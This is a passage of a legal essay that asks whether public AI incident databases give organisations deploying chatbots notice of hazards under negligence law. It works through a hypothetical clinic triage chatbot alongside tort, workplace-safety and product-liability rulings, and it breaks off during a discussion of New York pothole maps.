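# When public AI incident reports should raise the standard of care

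## What notice means in negligence law and what an AI incident record is

Negligence is the part of tort law that makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Whether someone was careless depends partly on what they knew, or should have known, about the danger. An AI incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or allegedly did so. Several groups have been collecting such reports in public databases since 2018, and courts and regulators keep their own records. Once reports about similar systems are public, does an organisation that uses AI have to act on them? In legal terms, the question is whether the reports gave it notice of a hazard and so raised the standard of care, meaning the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable person or organisation in the circumstances.

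Suppose a clinic puts a triage chatbot on its website late in 2026. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot recommends going to the emergency department, making an appointment, or resting at home. It tells a patient with worsening breathlessness to see a doctor within 48 hours. The patient stays at home, goes into respiratory failure, and later sues. The clinic's managers answer that they did not know the chatbot could make this mistake.

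They could have found out quite a lot. From 2017 the British cancer specialist David Watkins publicly criticised Babylon Health's symptom-checking chatbot and posted videos that, Watkins argued, showed it missing warning signs of serious illness. The medical journal BMJ covered the dispute in *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020). In one test Watkins entered a fictitious 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, and according to MedCity News the chatbot gave gastritis or a sickle cell crisis as the likely diagnosis. In February 2026 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, using 60 invented patient scenarios. The tool rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* lists impending respiratory failure among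 the cases the tool directed to an evaluation in 24 to 48 hours, which is almost exactly what happened to the clinic's patient.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists both episodes in its public incident monitor, although Watkins's smoker and Mount Sinai's patients did not exist. An AI-written explanation in the OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) nevertheless classes the Mount Sinai study as an incident that led to harm. The clinic was using neither product, so what should it have known and done?

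### Where knowledge enters a negligence claim

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, gives duty, breach, causation and injury as the usual elements of a negligence claim. The patient has to show that they are more than 50% likely.

Duty is rarely in dispute, because courts now treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. But some courts rule that a defendant owed no duty because the harm was unforeseeable. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, disapproves of that practice. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that the Restatement's drafters thought judges were using "duty" to take a question about carelessness away from the jury.

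Knowledge matters most in deciding breach, the failure to take reasonable care. The Restatement has the jury weigh the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Zipursky draws attention to the word "foreseeable". The jury asks what a reasonable person would have seen at the time, not how large the risk looks in hindsight or what this particular defendant had in mind. Honest ignorance is therefore a weak defence for the clinic if a reasonable clinic would have known about the risk.

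Causation has two parts. First, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened but for the clinic's carelessness, so a failure to read incident reports matters only if reading them would have led the clinic to prevent the injury. Second, the harm must be of the kind that made the conduct careless, which lawyers call proximate cause. In the standard example, a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was careless because someone might have been shot, and a bruised foot is not part of that risk. However, Choi writes that the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the defendant should have foreseen its general nature.

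The last element, injury, does not depend on what the defendant knew, but it limits which events reach a court. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, supports no claim, however risky the conduct. Other organisations may still learn of the risk from a record of it.

### The Carroll Towing formula

The Restatement's three factors put into words a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore on the afternoon of 3 January 1944. The next day two men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines, a row of barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

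Had the owner been careless in leaving the barge unattended? Hand's answer was that it depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution when

B < P × L

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. With barges shifting constantly in a crowded wartime harbour, the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

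The court also considered whether the bargee's absence caused each loss. The men from the tug would have ignored any protest from him, so his absence did not cause the collision, and the owner recovered the collision loss in full. But a bargee on board would have discovered the leak, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Two of the earlier barge cases that Hand surveyed came out differently, largely because of a warning. In *The Sadie*, the court found negligence where a barge had no bargee on board "in the face of storm warnings". In *The Trenton*, a storm arose while the bargee was away for the night, and the court excused the vessel because no danger was apparent when he left. If an incident report raises the standard of care, it probably does so in the same way. The rule remains "take reasonable care", but a reasonable person has to take account of a higher probability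 of harm, and a precaution that used to be optional becomes required. A report might also change the other two variables, by showing that the harm is worse than people assumed or by describing a cheap fix.

Common practice is relevant to the standard of care but usually not decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of due care, even though going without one was common. Medicine is an exception. Choi notes that courts generally hold physicians to customary care, so a doctor is liable only for departing from an established practice of the profession. If a court treated a clinic's choice of chatbot as a medical judgment, published incidents might do little to raise the standard of care until other clinics had begun to act on them, but they could raise it immediately if the court treated the choice as an ordinary business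 decision.

### Actual notice, constructive notice and foreseeability

Actual notice is real knowledge of a hazard. California's Civil Code, quoted in the old mortgage case *Prouty v. Devin*, describes it as "express information of a fact". The clinic would have actual notice if an earlier patient had complained that the chatbot played down chest pain.

Constructive notice is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who would have had it by taking reasonable care to find out. Its definitions differ in ways that matter for databases. Under section 19 of the same code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a person must first have actual notice of circumstances that would make a prudent person inquire. The law then attributes to that person whatever the inquiry might have revealed. The South Carolina Bar's *§ 31-23 Premises Liability* (2016), a model jury instruction, does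 not require actual notice of such circumstances. Under that instruction, a party has constructive notice if a dangerous condition existed for so long that the party should have discovered it with reasonable care.

Neither definition fits an incident database neatly. The South Carolina instruction is about an owner's own premises, whereas an incident database describes incidents that happened elsewhere. In property law, recording statutes make a recorded mortgage count against later lenders whether or not they searched the public register. No such statute covers AI incident databases, so a patient who relies on one has to argue from reasonable care.

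Foreseeability is broader than notice. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of that general kind, and it can be foreseeable even when no record exists. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses lawyers who filed citations that an AI system had invented. It argues on engineering grounds that if fabrication is a calculable result of how the model works and what goes into it, a lawyer cannot call it an unimaginable surprise.

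Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how generally one describes it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyers would describe the risk broadly (scheduling software can endanger patients), while the defendant would point to the peculiar chain of events inside the system. Abungu favors the broad description, as do the legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, whose work the article builds on. The article also cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who find it unclear how courts will decide.

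The broad description also has a weakness. Everybody knows that chatbots make mistakes, which is enough to make harm foreseeable in general but gives the clinic hardly any idea of P. Without some idea of P, nobody can say whether a nurse on the night shift is worth the money. A report that similar tools missed respiratory failure is much more useful for making that judgment.

Selbst (2020) is more pessimistic in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*. Selbst argues that many AI tools exist to find patterns people cannot see, so their users often cannot tell an error from a success, and particular errors are routinely unforeseeable. Negligence law normally copes with a new technology because courts and users gain experience with it. Selbst doubts this will happen fast enough with AI, because companies are secretive, the technology develops quickly and much depends on context. Public incident records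 might supply some of the missing experience.

### The kinds of record

Press-based databases, chiefly the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC, gather cases mostly from news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes. Companies send mandatory confidential reports to regulators, which do not publish them in full. Court rulings contain a judge's findings about what went wrong, for instance when a lawyer filed invented citations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs two much older systems. MAUDE is a public database of reports that medical devices may have malfunctioned or caused death or injury, and FAERS holds reports of suspected harm from medicines.

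### From a report to a precaution

For a report to raise what the law expects of the clinic, five things have to be true.

1. Somebody recorded the earlier event.
2. The clinic could get at the record before its own patient came to harm.
3. A reasonable clinic would have looked.
4. The recorded event resembles the clinic's own use of AI.
5. There was an affordable precaution that would have made a difference.

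Any of these can fail, and recording often does because few people are required to do it. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but that no comparable requirement existed for chatbots. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that the AI repositories depend on media coverage and voluntary submissions, so a failure that no journalist hears about may leave no public trace. Even when a record exists, it may stay in a vendor's complaints folder, where it doesn't help other customers.

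Whether a reasonable deployer would look is the most contested of the five. McGregor (2020), who introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, clearly hoped so. The paper describes a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and gets 40 reports, including one about a man who was arrested after his "good morning" was translated as "attack them". McGregor wrote that once people list and share bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". That is too strong if taken literally, because a manager who never opens the database stays ignorant. The legal question is whether such ignorance is still excusable. An official comment to the Restatement helps the patient here, because it says reasonable care sometimes requires a person to gather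 information about the probability of injury, though this does not mean that every small clinic must search every database.

Whether incidents resemble each other again depends on how they are described. The AI Incident Database defines a repeat strictly, as a "variant" with the same causes, the same harms and the same AI system. Under that definition, nothing that happened with ChatGPT Health or Babylon counts against a clinic using a different product. A looser standard that covered all medical chatbot cases would include too many that show little about triage. One example is the database's *Incident 1281*, in which two patients in Hyderabad allegedly came to harm by following ChatGPT's advice, one by stopping transplant medication and the other by giving up salt. Courts use their own test, substantial similarity, to decide whether earlier incidents are close enough to be evidence.

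The Mount Sinai study suggests an inexpensive precaution, which is to test the tool before launch on cases where the danger is not obvious. Its lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said that the tool did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke and struggled where the danger was less obvious. A clinic that tested only a dozen textbook emergencies might have seen a perfect score and missed this weakness. Adding the less obvious cases would have cost little more. Sending every breathing complaint to a nurse would be safer still, but it takes staff time, so the formula is needed to judge whether the added safety justifies the burden. A precaution need not repair the system. For example, McGregor's risk officer cannot stop mistranslations but can label the text as machine-translated.

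### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI model. A deployer, such as the clinic, uses an AI system in its work or offers it to others. Often a vendor between them turns the model into a product. Deployers are harder to charge with knowledge because they see less of the system and rarely receive anyone else's complaints. A developer has test results and risk analyses, and *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that such internal documents are admissible to prove what a company knew. The clinic may have a contract, a sales presentation and whatever its own patients tell it.

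One example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people seeking help with eating disorders. A company called Cass operated it, and researchers had designed it to give only prewritten answers. In May 2023 a user, Sharon Maxwell, made public Tessa's advice that she run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day of receiving her screenshots. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass had added generative AI in a systems upgrade the year before. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity, but the head of Cass said the change was part of the contract.

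On NEDA's account, the deployer did not know what kind of system it was offering. But it did have some actual notice, because in October 2022 the head of another eating disorders organisation had reported Tessa's advice to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. That text soon disappeared. Cass also described an episode in early 2023 involving the generative feature, and said that NEDA itself had reported it. NEDA's chief executive did not know which episode Cass meant, and Cass, citing the user's privacy, would not give details. Another charity considering the same product could not have learned of either complaint until the scandal broke. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), now filed in the AI Incident Database, then suggested that organisations thinking of replacing support staff with chatbots review the case first.

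Some arguments for holding developers liable do not apply to deployers. Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement because developers choose to build opaque systems and should not benefit when those systems behave unexpectedly. The clinic made no such choice, unless buying an opaque product counts as one. Yet Selbst warns against exempting users entirely, since a professional could then avoid the duty of care by buying a more sophisticated computer. We still expect a doctor to understand her tools well enough to use them carefully.

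*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law from the same year that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law applies to discrimination claims over consequential decisions that automated systems materially influenced, so a patient with an ordinary injury claim against a clinic would still have to rely on general negligence law.

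## Rulings on hazards a defendant should have discovered

The leading American cases on what a defendant should have discovered long predate website chatbots. They involve museum steps, parking lots, asbestos, antibiotics and tugboats, so in a suit under general negligence law, both the patient and the clinic would have to argue from them by analogy. Courts have asked much less of people who look after a building than of people who manufacture a product, and running a chatbot bought from a vendor is not quite like either.

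### Steps and parking lots

In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim of a man who had slipped on the museum's front steps, although a jury had found for him. As he fell, he saw a piece of waxy paper beside his foot. He thought it came from a concession stand that the museum had allowed on the plaza. Nobody had shown that the museum actually knew about the paper. For constructive notice, the court required a defect to be "visible and apparent" and to have existed long enough before the accident for employees to find and deal with it.

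No witness had seen the paper before the fall. Dirt or wear might have suggested that it had been there for a while, but the plaintiff described neither, so it could have landed seconds earlier. He had seen other papers on another part of the steps about ten minutes before, and the museum presumably knew that visitors drop litter, but the court held that neither fact gave the museum notice of the paper he slipped on. New York judges went on applying the test, for instance in the Appellate Division's *Franco v D'Agostino Supermarkets, Inc.*, where a supermarket won without a trial.

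Taken literally, *Gordon* would defeat most claims built on incident reports. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is like knowing that visitors drop litter, and a report about somebody else's chatbot resembles the papers on the other part of the steps. But litter is an unusually short-lived hazard. A chatbot that underrates breathlessness probably does so from its launch until somebody changes it, so the clinic has weeks or months to find the fault. The other half of the test, that the hazard be "visible and apparent", is harder for the patient to meet because nobody notices this kind of fault in passing. If an update introduces the fault, the time for discovering it also runs only from the update, as may have happened with the eating disorders chatbot Tessa.

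The man on the steps also argued that the museum had created the danger itself, but his lawyers had not put that argument to the jury, and the court refused to consider it. A clinic that wrote bad instructions for its own chatbot might well face the same argument.

Earlier incidents matter more in cases about crime. On a July evening in 1995, Shirley Posecai was putting her shopping into her car outside a Sam's Wholesale Club in Kenner, Louisiana, when a man hiding under the car grabbed her ankle and pointed a gun at her. She lost jewellery worth almost $19,000 and sued the store for leaving the parking lot unguarded. The lower courts agreed with her, but the Louisiana Supreme Court did not. Justice Marcus's opinion in *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1999) sets out four tests that American courts have used to decide whether a business should have foreseen a crime:

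- Under the specific harm rule, the owner has to act only on learning of an imminent attack. Most courts now find this too narrow.
- Under the prior similar incidents test, earlier crimes on or near the premises put the owner on notice, depending on how recent, frequent and similar they were.
- The totality of the circumstances test, the most common, adds anything else that bears on the risk, such as the layout of the site and crime in the neighbourhood. An owner can be liable under it for the first attack.
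- The balancing test, from California and Tennessee, weighs the foreseeability and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it.

Louisiana chose the balancing test, which is close to Hand's formula. Under this test, a duty to hire guards requires a very high degree of foreseeability, while a lower degree may oblige a business to install cameras, improve the lighting or trim the shrubbery.

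Posecai's expert counted 83 crimes against the person at thirteen other businesses on the block over six and a half years. There had been three at Sam's. One victim was a delivery man asleep in his truck after midnight, and another was an employee whose purse was snatched, apparently by her husband. The third crime was the mugging of a customer in 1992. The court compared that one mugging with the large number of customers who had used the lot and concluded that the risk was very low, too low to require even the cheaper security measures. Posecai's expert had called the area "heavily crime impacted" but had not compared it with any other part of the city.

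Justice Lemmon's concurring opinion is even less encouraging for someone relying on a national database. The company had surveyed crime at its own stores in 1994 and found that the vast majority of offences against customers and employees took place in parking lots. Lemmon thought this finding was a cause for concern, but not enough to require outside guards or cameras, at least in daylight, at a store that had had almost no trouble outdoors.

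Still, a court might well be harder on the clinic. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from strangers' crimes, but the clinic chose the chatbot and invited patients to rely on it. Copies of the same software are also more alike than parking lots are, so another clinic's accident with the identical product is more like a mugging in one's own lot than one down the street.

### Manufacturers as experts

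Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. He died before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge Wisdom, writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument and held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes that it knows of them. It must also test its product as thoroughly as the danger warrants, and cannot leave others "to sound the hue and cry". None of these companies had ever tested the effect of its insulation on the workers who used it.

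The research available to an expert was less clear-cut than the outcome suggests. Dozens of articles on asbestos appeared before 1935, but much of the early research concerned textile workers. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. However, 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. In 1965 a team led by I. J. Selikoff examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. The court still allowed the jury to find that the danger had been foreseeable when the companies sold the products that injured Borel, some of them decades earlier.

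So an expert may have to consider reports from a neighbouring trade, and should notice when a reassuring study was done too early to detect harm. A developer whose triage chatbot has been on sale for three months without a complaint is in roughly the same position as the shipyards in 1945, because any harm may not have had time to appear.

*Borel* was a strict liability case, so a seller could be liable for a defective product without having been careless. But Wisdom explained that when the defect is a missing warning, the seller has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen, which is much the same standard as in negligence. In a later insulator's case, Judge Goldberg, writing for the same court, refused to treat *Borel* as establishing that all asbestos products were unreasonably dangerous as a matter of law.

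Much can also depend on which side has to prove what an expert could have known, as *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, decided by the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1984, shows. Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because she had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child. Her father, a doctor and pharmacist, said he had given her Declomycin, which Lederle made, between 1960 and the end of 1963. A 1956 article had reported that tetracycline accumulated in the growing bones and teeth of mice, and a 1959 article had reported dark stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses. Lederle's expert replied that these were unusual patients. Declomycin had gone on sale only in 1959, too recently for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth. The jury found for Lederle.

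Justice Schreiber's opinion in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) sent the case back for a new trial. Schreiber defined constructive knowledge as what a defendant should have known from information that was "reasonably available or obtainable" and that should have alerted a reasonably prudent person to act. Complaints of a side effect from a substantial number of doctors or consumers would have been enough to require a warning, so the information need not come from scientists. In fields that affect public health, a manufacturer may even have to seek out information about how the public uses its product.

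Lederle had proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines in November 1962. The FDA left Declomycin out, saying there was practically no specific clinical evidence against it. Eight doctors complained to the company about stained teeth in 1963, and the Declomycin warning appeared that December. Schreiber found overwhelming evidence that Lederle knew of the danger by the end of 1962. He saw nothing in the FDA's rules at the time that prevented a company from adding a warning on its own initiative.

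For the retrial, Schreiber required Lederle to prove that the information had not been reasonably available. The New Jersey Courts place the same burden on defendants in a model jury instruction for design-defect cases. But Schreiber confined the rule to strict liability, and in an ordinary negligence claim the injured person must still prove that the defendant knew or should have known of the hazard. A developer facing the New Jersey rule would have to explain why it had missed a public incident report, while a patient suing the clinic for negligence would have to show that the clinic should have found it.

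Massachusetts courts had gone further still, presuming until 1998 that a manufacturer knew every risk of its product, even those that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale. In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court abandoned this hindsight rule. It instead held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, including whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and to a continuing duty to warn of risks discovered after the sale. The court reasoned that the law should induce conduct that people are capable of. The change did not affect the outcome for Florence Vassallo, because the court upheld her verdict on the ground of negligence.

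*Vassallo* is more useful here for how the judges handled complaints. Vassallo's silicone breast implants, made in 1976, had leaked. In that year alone, the manufacturer had received 129 complaints of ruptured implants. The trial judge let the jurors see other people's complaints but told them to treat these as evidence of what the company "was being told", not as proof that the complaints were true. The complaints were sorted by type of implant and problem. Those about a double-walled model, filled with both gel and saline, counted only on the question of rupture, because its shell was made of the same material as Vassallo's.

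If two chatbots are built on the same underlying model, a court could similarly admit complaints about one as evidence in a case about the other, to the extent that the fault lies in the part they share. It could do so before anyone had investigated the complaints. When *Vassallo* was decided, no epidemiological study had definitively linked silicone implants to the immune disease that the plaintiff's experts described.

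The court did say, in manufacturers' favour, that failing to test a product is not a separate ground of liability. Evidence that a manufacturer did not test is relevant only if testing would have revealed something useful. For chatbots, a published experiment like Mount Sinai's might provide evidence of what testing would have revealed, because it describes an actual test and the errors it exposed.

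### Does the expert standard reach users?

Schreiber's strict standard mostly does not apply to the clinic. Schreiber was strict because a manufacturer is the expert, often does its own testing, and puts the product on the market for profit. That describes a developer but not the clinic.

In *Feldman*, Schreiber also reviewed earlier New Jersey cases about people who had only used a product on somebody else. In one, a hypodermic needle broke off in a patient's jaw, but the dentist was not strictly liable because he had not created the defect and was in no position to discover it. In another, the court held a beauty salon strictly liable after a permanent wave gave a customer dermatitis. It distinguished hairdressers from doctors and dentists, whose services it considered too important to public health for such a rule. On that reasoning, a clinic using a chatbot would be liable only for negligence,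 but a shop whose chatbot recommended a harmful product might be strictly liable. This assumes that a court would treat a chatbot as a product.

A defendant judged in negligence can still be liable for a danger it didn't know about. Schreiber's definition of constructive knowledge refers to a person of reasonable intelligence "or of the superior expertise of the defendant". A hospital chain with its own department for evaluating software should therefore discover more than a practice with two doctors and a receptionist would. Once a deployer learns of a danger, it may be solely liable. In *Borel*, Wisdom noted that a manufacturer is generally not to blame where an intermediary has been warned and deliberately passes the product on without a warning. Until that happens, the manufacturer must try to warn the people at risk itself rather than leave that to its customers.

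### Hazards an industry recognises

Workplace safety law comes closer to treating a user as knowing what other people know. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, as quoted in *The General Duty Clause of the Vermont Occupational Safety and Health Act*. Most employers did not make the machines and chemicals in question, which raises the question of whose recognition counts.

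In *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. said in a footnote that a hazard can be "recognized" even if the employer does not know about it, as long as the industry does. Courts still cite the footnote. In *Southern Ohio Building Systems Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, for example, another appeals court drew on it for a test based first on the employer's own knowledge and, if the employer had none, on the standard of knowledge in the industry.

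If this rule applied to AI, the clinic could not defend itself by saying that its managers never read about ChatGPT Health. The patient would only have to show that people in the clinic's line of business knew that triage chatbots miss emergencies.

*National Realty* shows that recognition of a hazard may not be enough by itself to sustain a safety citation. A foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when the engine stalled on a dirt ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled over and killed him. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to safety citations, the company did not dispute that such riding was a recognised hazard. The company had told workers not to ride on equipment, and Quimbee's summary of the case mentions that earlier riders had been made to stop. The commission upheld the citation, but the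 appeals court set it aside because the government had not specified what else the company should have done, or shown that more training or supervision was feasible and would have worked. The government could not fill this gap with suggestions first offered after the hearing, a point that a later court recalled in *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*.

A ruling can also depend on which industry's knowledge counts. In the *R.L. Sanders Roofing Company* case, a worker pulling a spreader of hot tar backed off the edge of a flat roof. A safety expert testified that this was a recognised hazard. The judge who first heard the case found that the construction industry recognised it but the roofing industry did not, and classed the employer as a roofer. The clinic would no doubt argue that it belongs to the medical industry, where perhaps few people follow chatbot incidents,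 while the patient would argue that it had gone into digital health.

Technical standards are often evidence of what an industry knows. An article in the National Law Review lists guidance from bodies such as the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association, and adds that the government can also rely on common sense, but only where the hazard is flagrant or obvious. A published standard on testing medical chatbots would therefore be stronger evidence that the industry recognized a hazard than a few scattered incident reports. Even then, the patient could use the Act only as an analogy, because it protects employees, government inspectors enforce it, and it expressly leaves employers' ordinary liability for injuries unchanged.

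### When the whole industry lags

A test based on industry knowledge would excuse every clinic from reading incident reports if none of them did. The standard answer to this problem is the 1932 tugboat ruling, which held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when an easterly gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. In the trial court's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the cargo owners complained that neither tug had a radio that could receive the bad-weather forecasts broadcast the day before the storm. Four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and sheltered safely in Delaware, according to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*. No statute required a radio, but witnesses at the trial said that carrying one was almost universal.

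Judge Learned Hand reached the same result in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), though he did not think there was any such general custom. In a passage reproduced in Whitney's course materials for *Economics 319*, he observed that only one company equipped its tugs with radios, and that elsewhere the sets belonged to the crew and were "partly a toy". But a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and obviously a great protection. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that in the end the courts must say what is required.

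Of these cases, this one is the closest to the problem of public incident records. The tugs' owner did not know that the storm was coming, and lost because it had not given the tugs a means of hearing warnings. By the same reasoning, a clinic could be careless for having no way to learn of chatbot failures, even if no other clinic had one either.

The analogy is limited because most AI incident reports show only that a type of harm sometimes occurs, while a storm forecast covers one stretch of coast on one day and a tug captain knows how to respond to it. The Mount Sinai study is closer to a forecast because it identifies a condition and the kind of bad advice to expect. Hand's ruling would also be of little use to the patient if a court deferred to medical custom.

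### Legislation in Europe and Colorado

European law holds the producer of a defective product liable even without fault, but allows a defence based on what was knowable. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 excused a producer who could prove that, when the product went into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for the defect to be discovered. When the United Kingdom put the directive into its own law, it worded the defence around what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered. The European Commission thought this too generous to producers and sued.

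The Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, because British judges could still interpret the British statute as the directive required, and the Commission had cited no British ruling that did otherwise. Under the court's strict reading of the directive, a producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of what it actually knew or what its industry usually does. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

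Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, explained accessibility by comparing two researchers. One works at an American university and publishes in an international English-language journal. The other works in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to expect a European producer to know about the second researcher's work. But he thought a single isolated opinion that a product might be dangerous would make the risk foreseeable if producers could access it, even without a scientific consensus. Machine translation has since made the language part of the example look dated, but a journal that nobody outside Manchuria can obtain is still inaccessible.

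Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old law for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product and keeps the defence, although member states may set it aside in some circumstances. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Developers often control software for years through updates, so they may have to take account of incidents published well after the sale. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A clinic that only uses a chatbot is not covered, but one that substantially modifies the product and puts it into service can legally become its manufacturer.

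Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required anyone deploying a high-risk AI system to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers who ran a risk-management programme, carried out impact assessments and met the Act's other requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The word "foreseeable" would presumably have let the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, cite published reports of bias in similar systems.

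The legislature postponed the duty from February to June 2026. The 2026 law that divides responsibility by relative fault appears to have replaced it before it took effect.

### Factors the rulings share

These courts answered different questions under different rules, but they repeatedly considered the same factors: how specific the warning was, how much time it left to act, whether the defendant could access it, how expert the defendant was, and how burdensome a search would have been.

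Parties in AI cases will probably argue most about how specific a defendant's knowledge of a hazard must be. *Gordon* seems to require knowledge of a particular piece of paper, while *Borel* charged insulation sellers with knowledge drawn partly from textile mills. I think the rulings differ because the harms came about differently.

Asbestos fibres do the same damage in a mill as in a shipyard, whereas litter on one step is not evidence of litter on the next. Chatbots fall between the two. The Mount Sinai result is a good reason to expect similar problems in the clinic's product if it runs on the same model as ChatGPT Health, but the result is nearly irrelevant if the product follows a hand-written decision tree. The clinic may not know which kind it has bought, but it can ask the vendor.

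The timing helps the patient's case because the clinic had months to act on the Mount Sinai study before it launched its chatbot. A deployer whose vendor had swapped the underlying model the week before would have a much better excuse. Leaving a chatbot running after launch is also an ongoing choice, and a report published after the launch can make that choice careless.

Anyone with a web browser can search the public AI databases, so the clinic could hardly argue that they were as hard to find as a journal in Manchuria, although courts have ruled separately on whether official databases and filed documents amount to notice. Complaints sent to a vendor are less accessible. The 129 complaints in *Vassallo* were good evidence against the company that received them but would have been poor evidence against a surgeon who had never seen them.

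How much a defendant should infer from what it finds depends on its expertise. A developer should be able to tell from the Mount Sinai study whether its own product is likely to share the weakness. The clinic's doctors know little about language models, but they know that worsening breathlessness can be an emergency, which is enough to write a few test cases.

The burden of discovering a hazard is easy to confuse with the burden of preventing harm from it. In *Posecai*, asking the police for their crime figures would have taken little effort, while posting guards would have been expensive, and the court focused on the guards. A court that separated the two burdens might find the clinic careless for never looking for the hazard, yet excuse it for not putting a nurse on every call. The clinic would probably have found the Mount Sinai study within an hour of reading, and testing the chatbot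 on a few dozen similar cases might have taken another day.

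## Rulings on official databases and filed reports as notice

New York City does not have to compensate someone who falls on a broken sidewalk unless it had already received written notice of the defect. This rule comes from the Pothole Law, a section of the city's Administrative Code. Constructive notice is not enough, so the injured person will usually lose if nobody wrote to the city, even if the crack was so old and wide that any inspector would have spotted it. The main exception is for defects that the city's own negligence created.

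The New York State Trial Lawyers Association set up the Big Apple Pothole and Sidewalk Protection Corporation to give New York City notice of street and sidewalk defects in bulk. The company marks defects on street maps and files the maps with the city's Department of Transportation. A straight line means a raised or uneven piece of sidewalk, a circle means a hole, and a line with a triangle at each end means a longer stretch of cracks and holes. New York courts accept a map as written notice of the defects marked on it. Few hazard databases have such an openly legal purpose, so disputes over these maps help show when an entry counts as notice.

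### What a pothole map has to show

In *Katz v. City of New York* (1995), a woman who had tripped on Second Avenue in February 1988 relied on a June 1986 map that marked the defect to show that the city had notice. The city produced a map from November 1987 with nothing marked at that spot. She argued that the city should have to prove it had repaired the sidewalk in between. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed, because she had to prove notice and the newer map was more likely to be accurate. The city never produced any record of a repair, so it's quite possible that the defect had been there all along and the newer map left it out.

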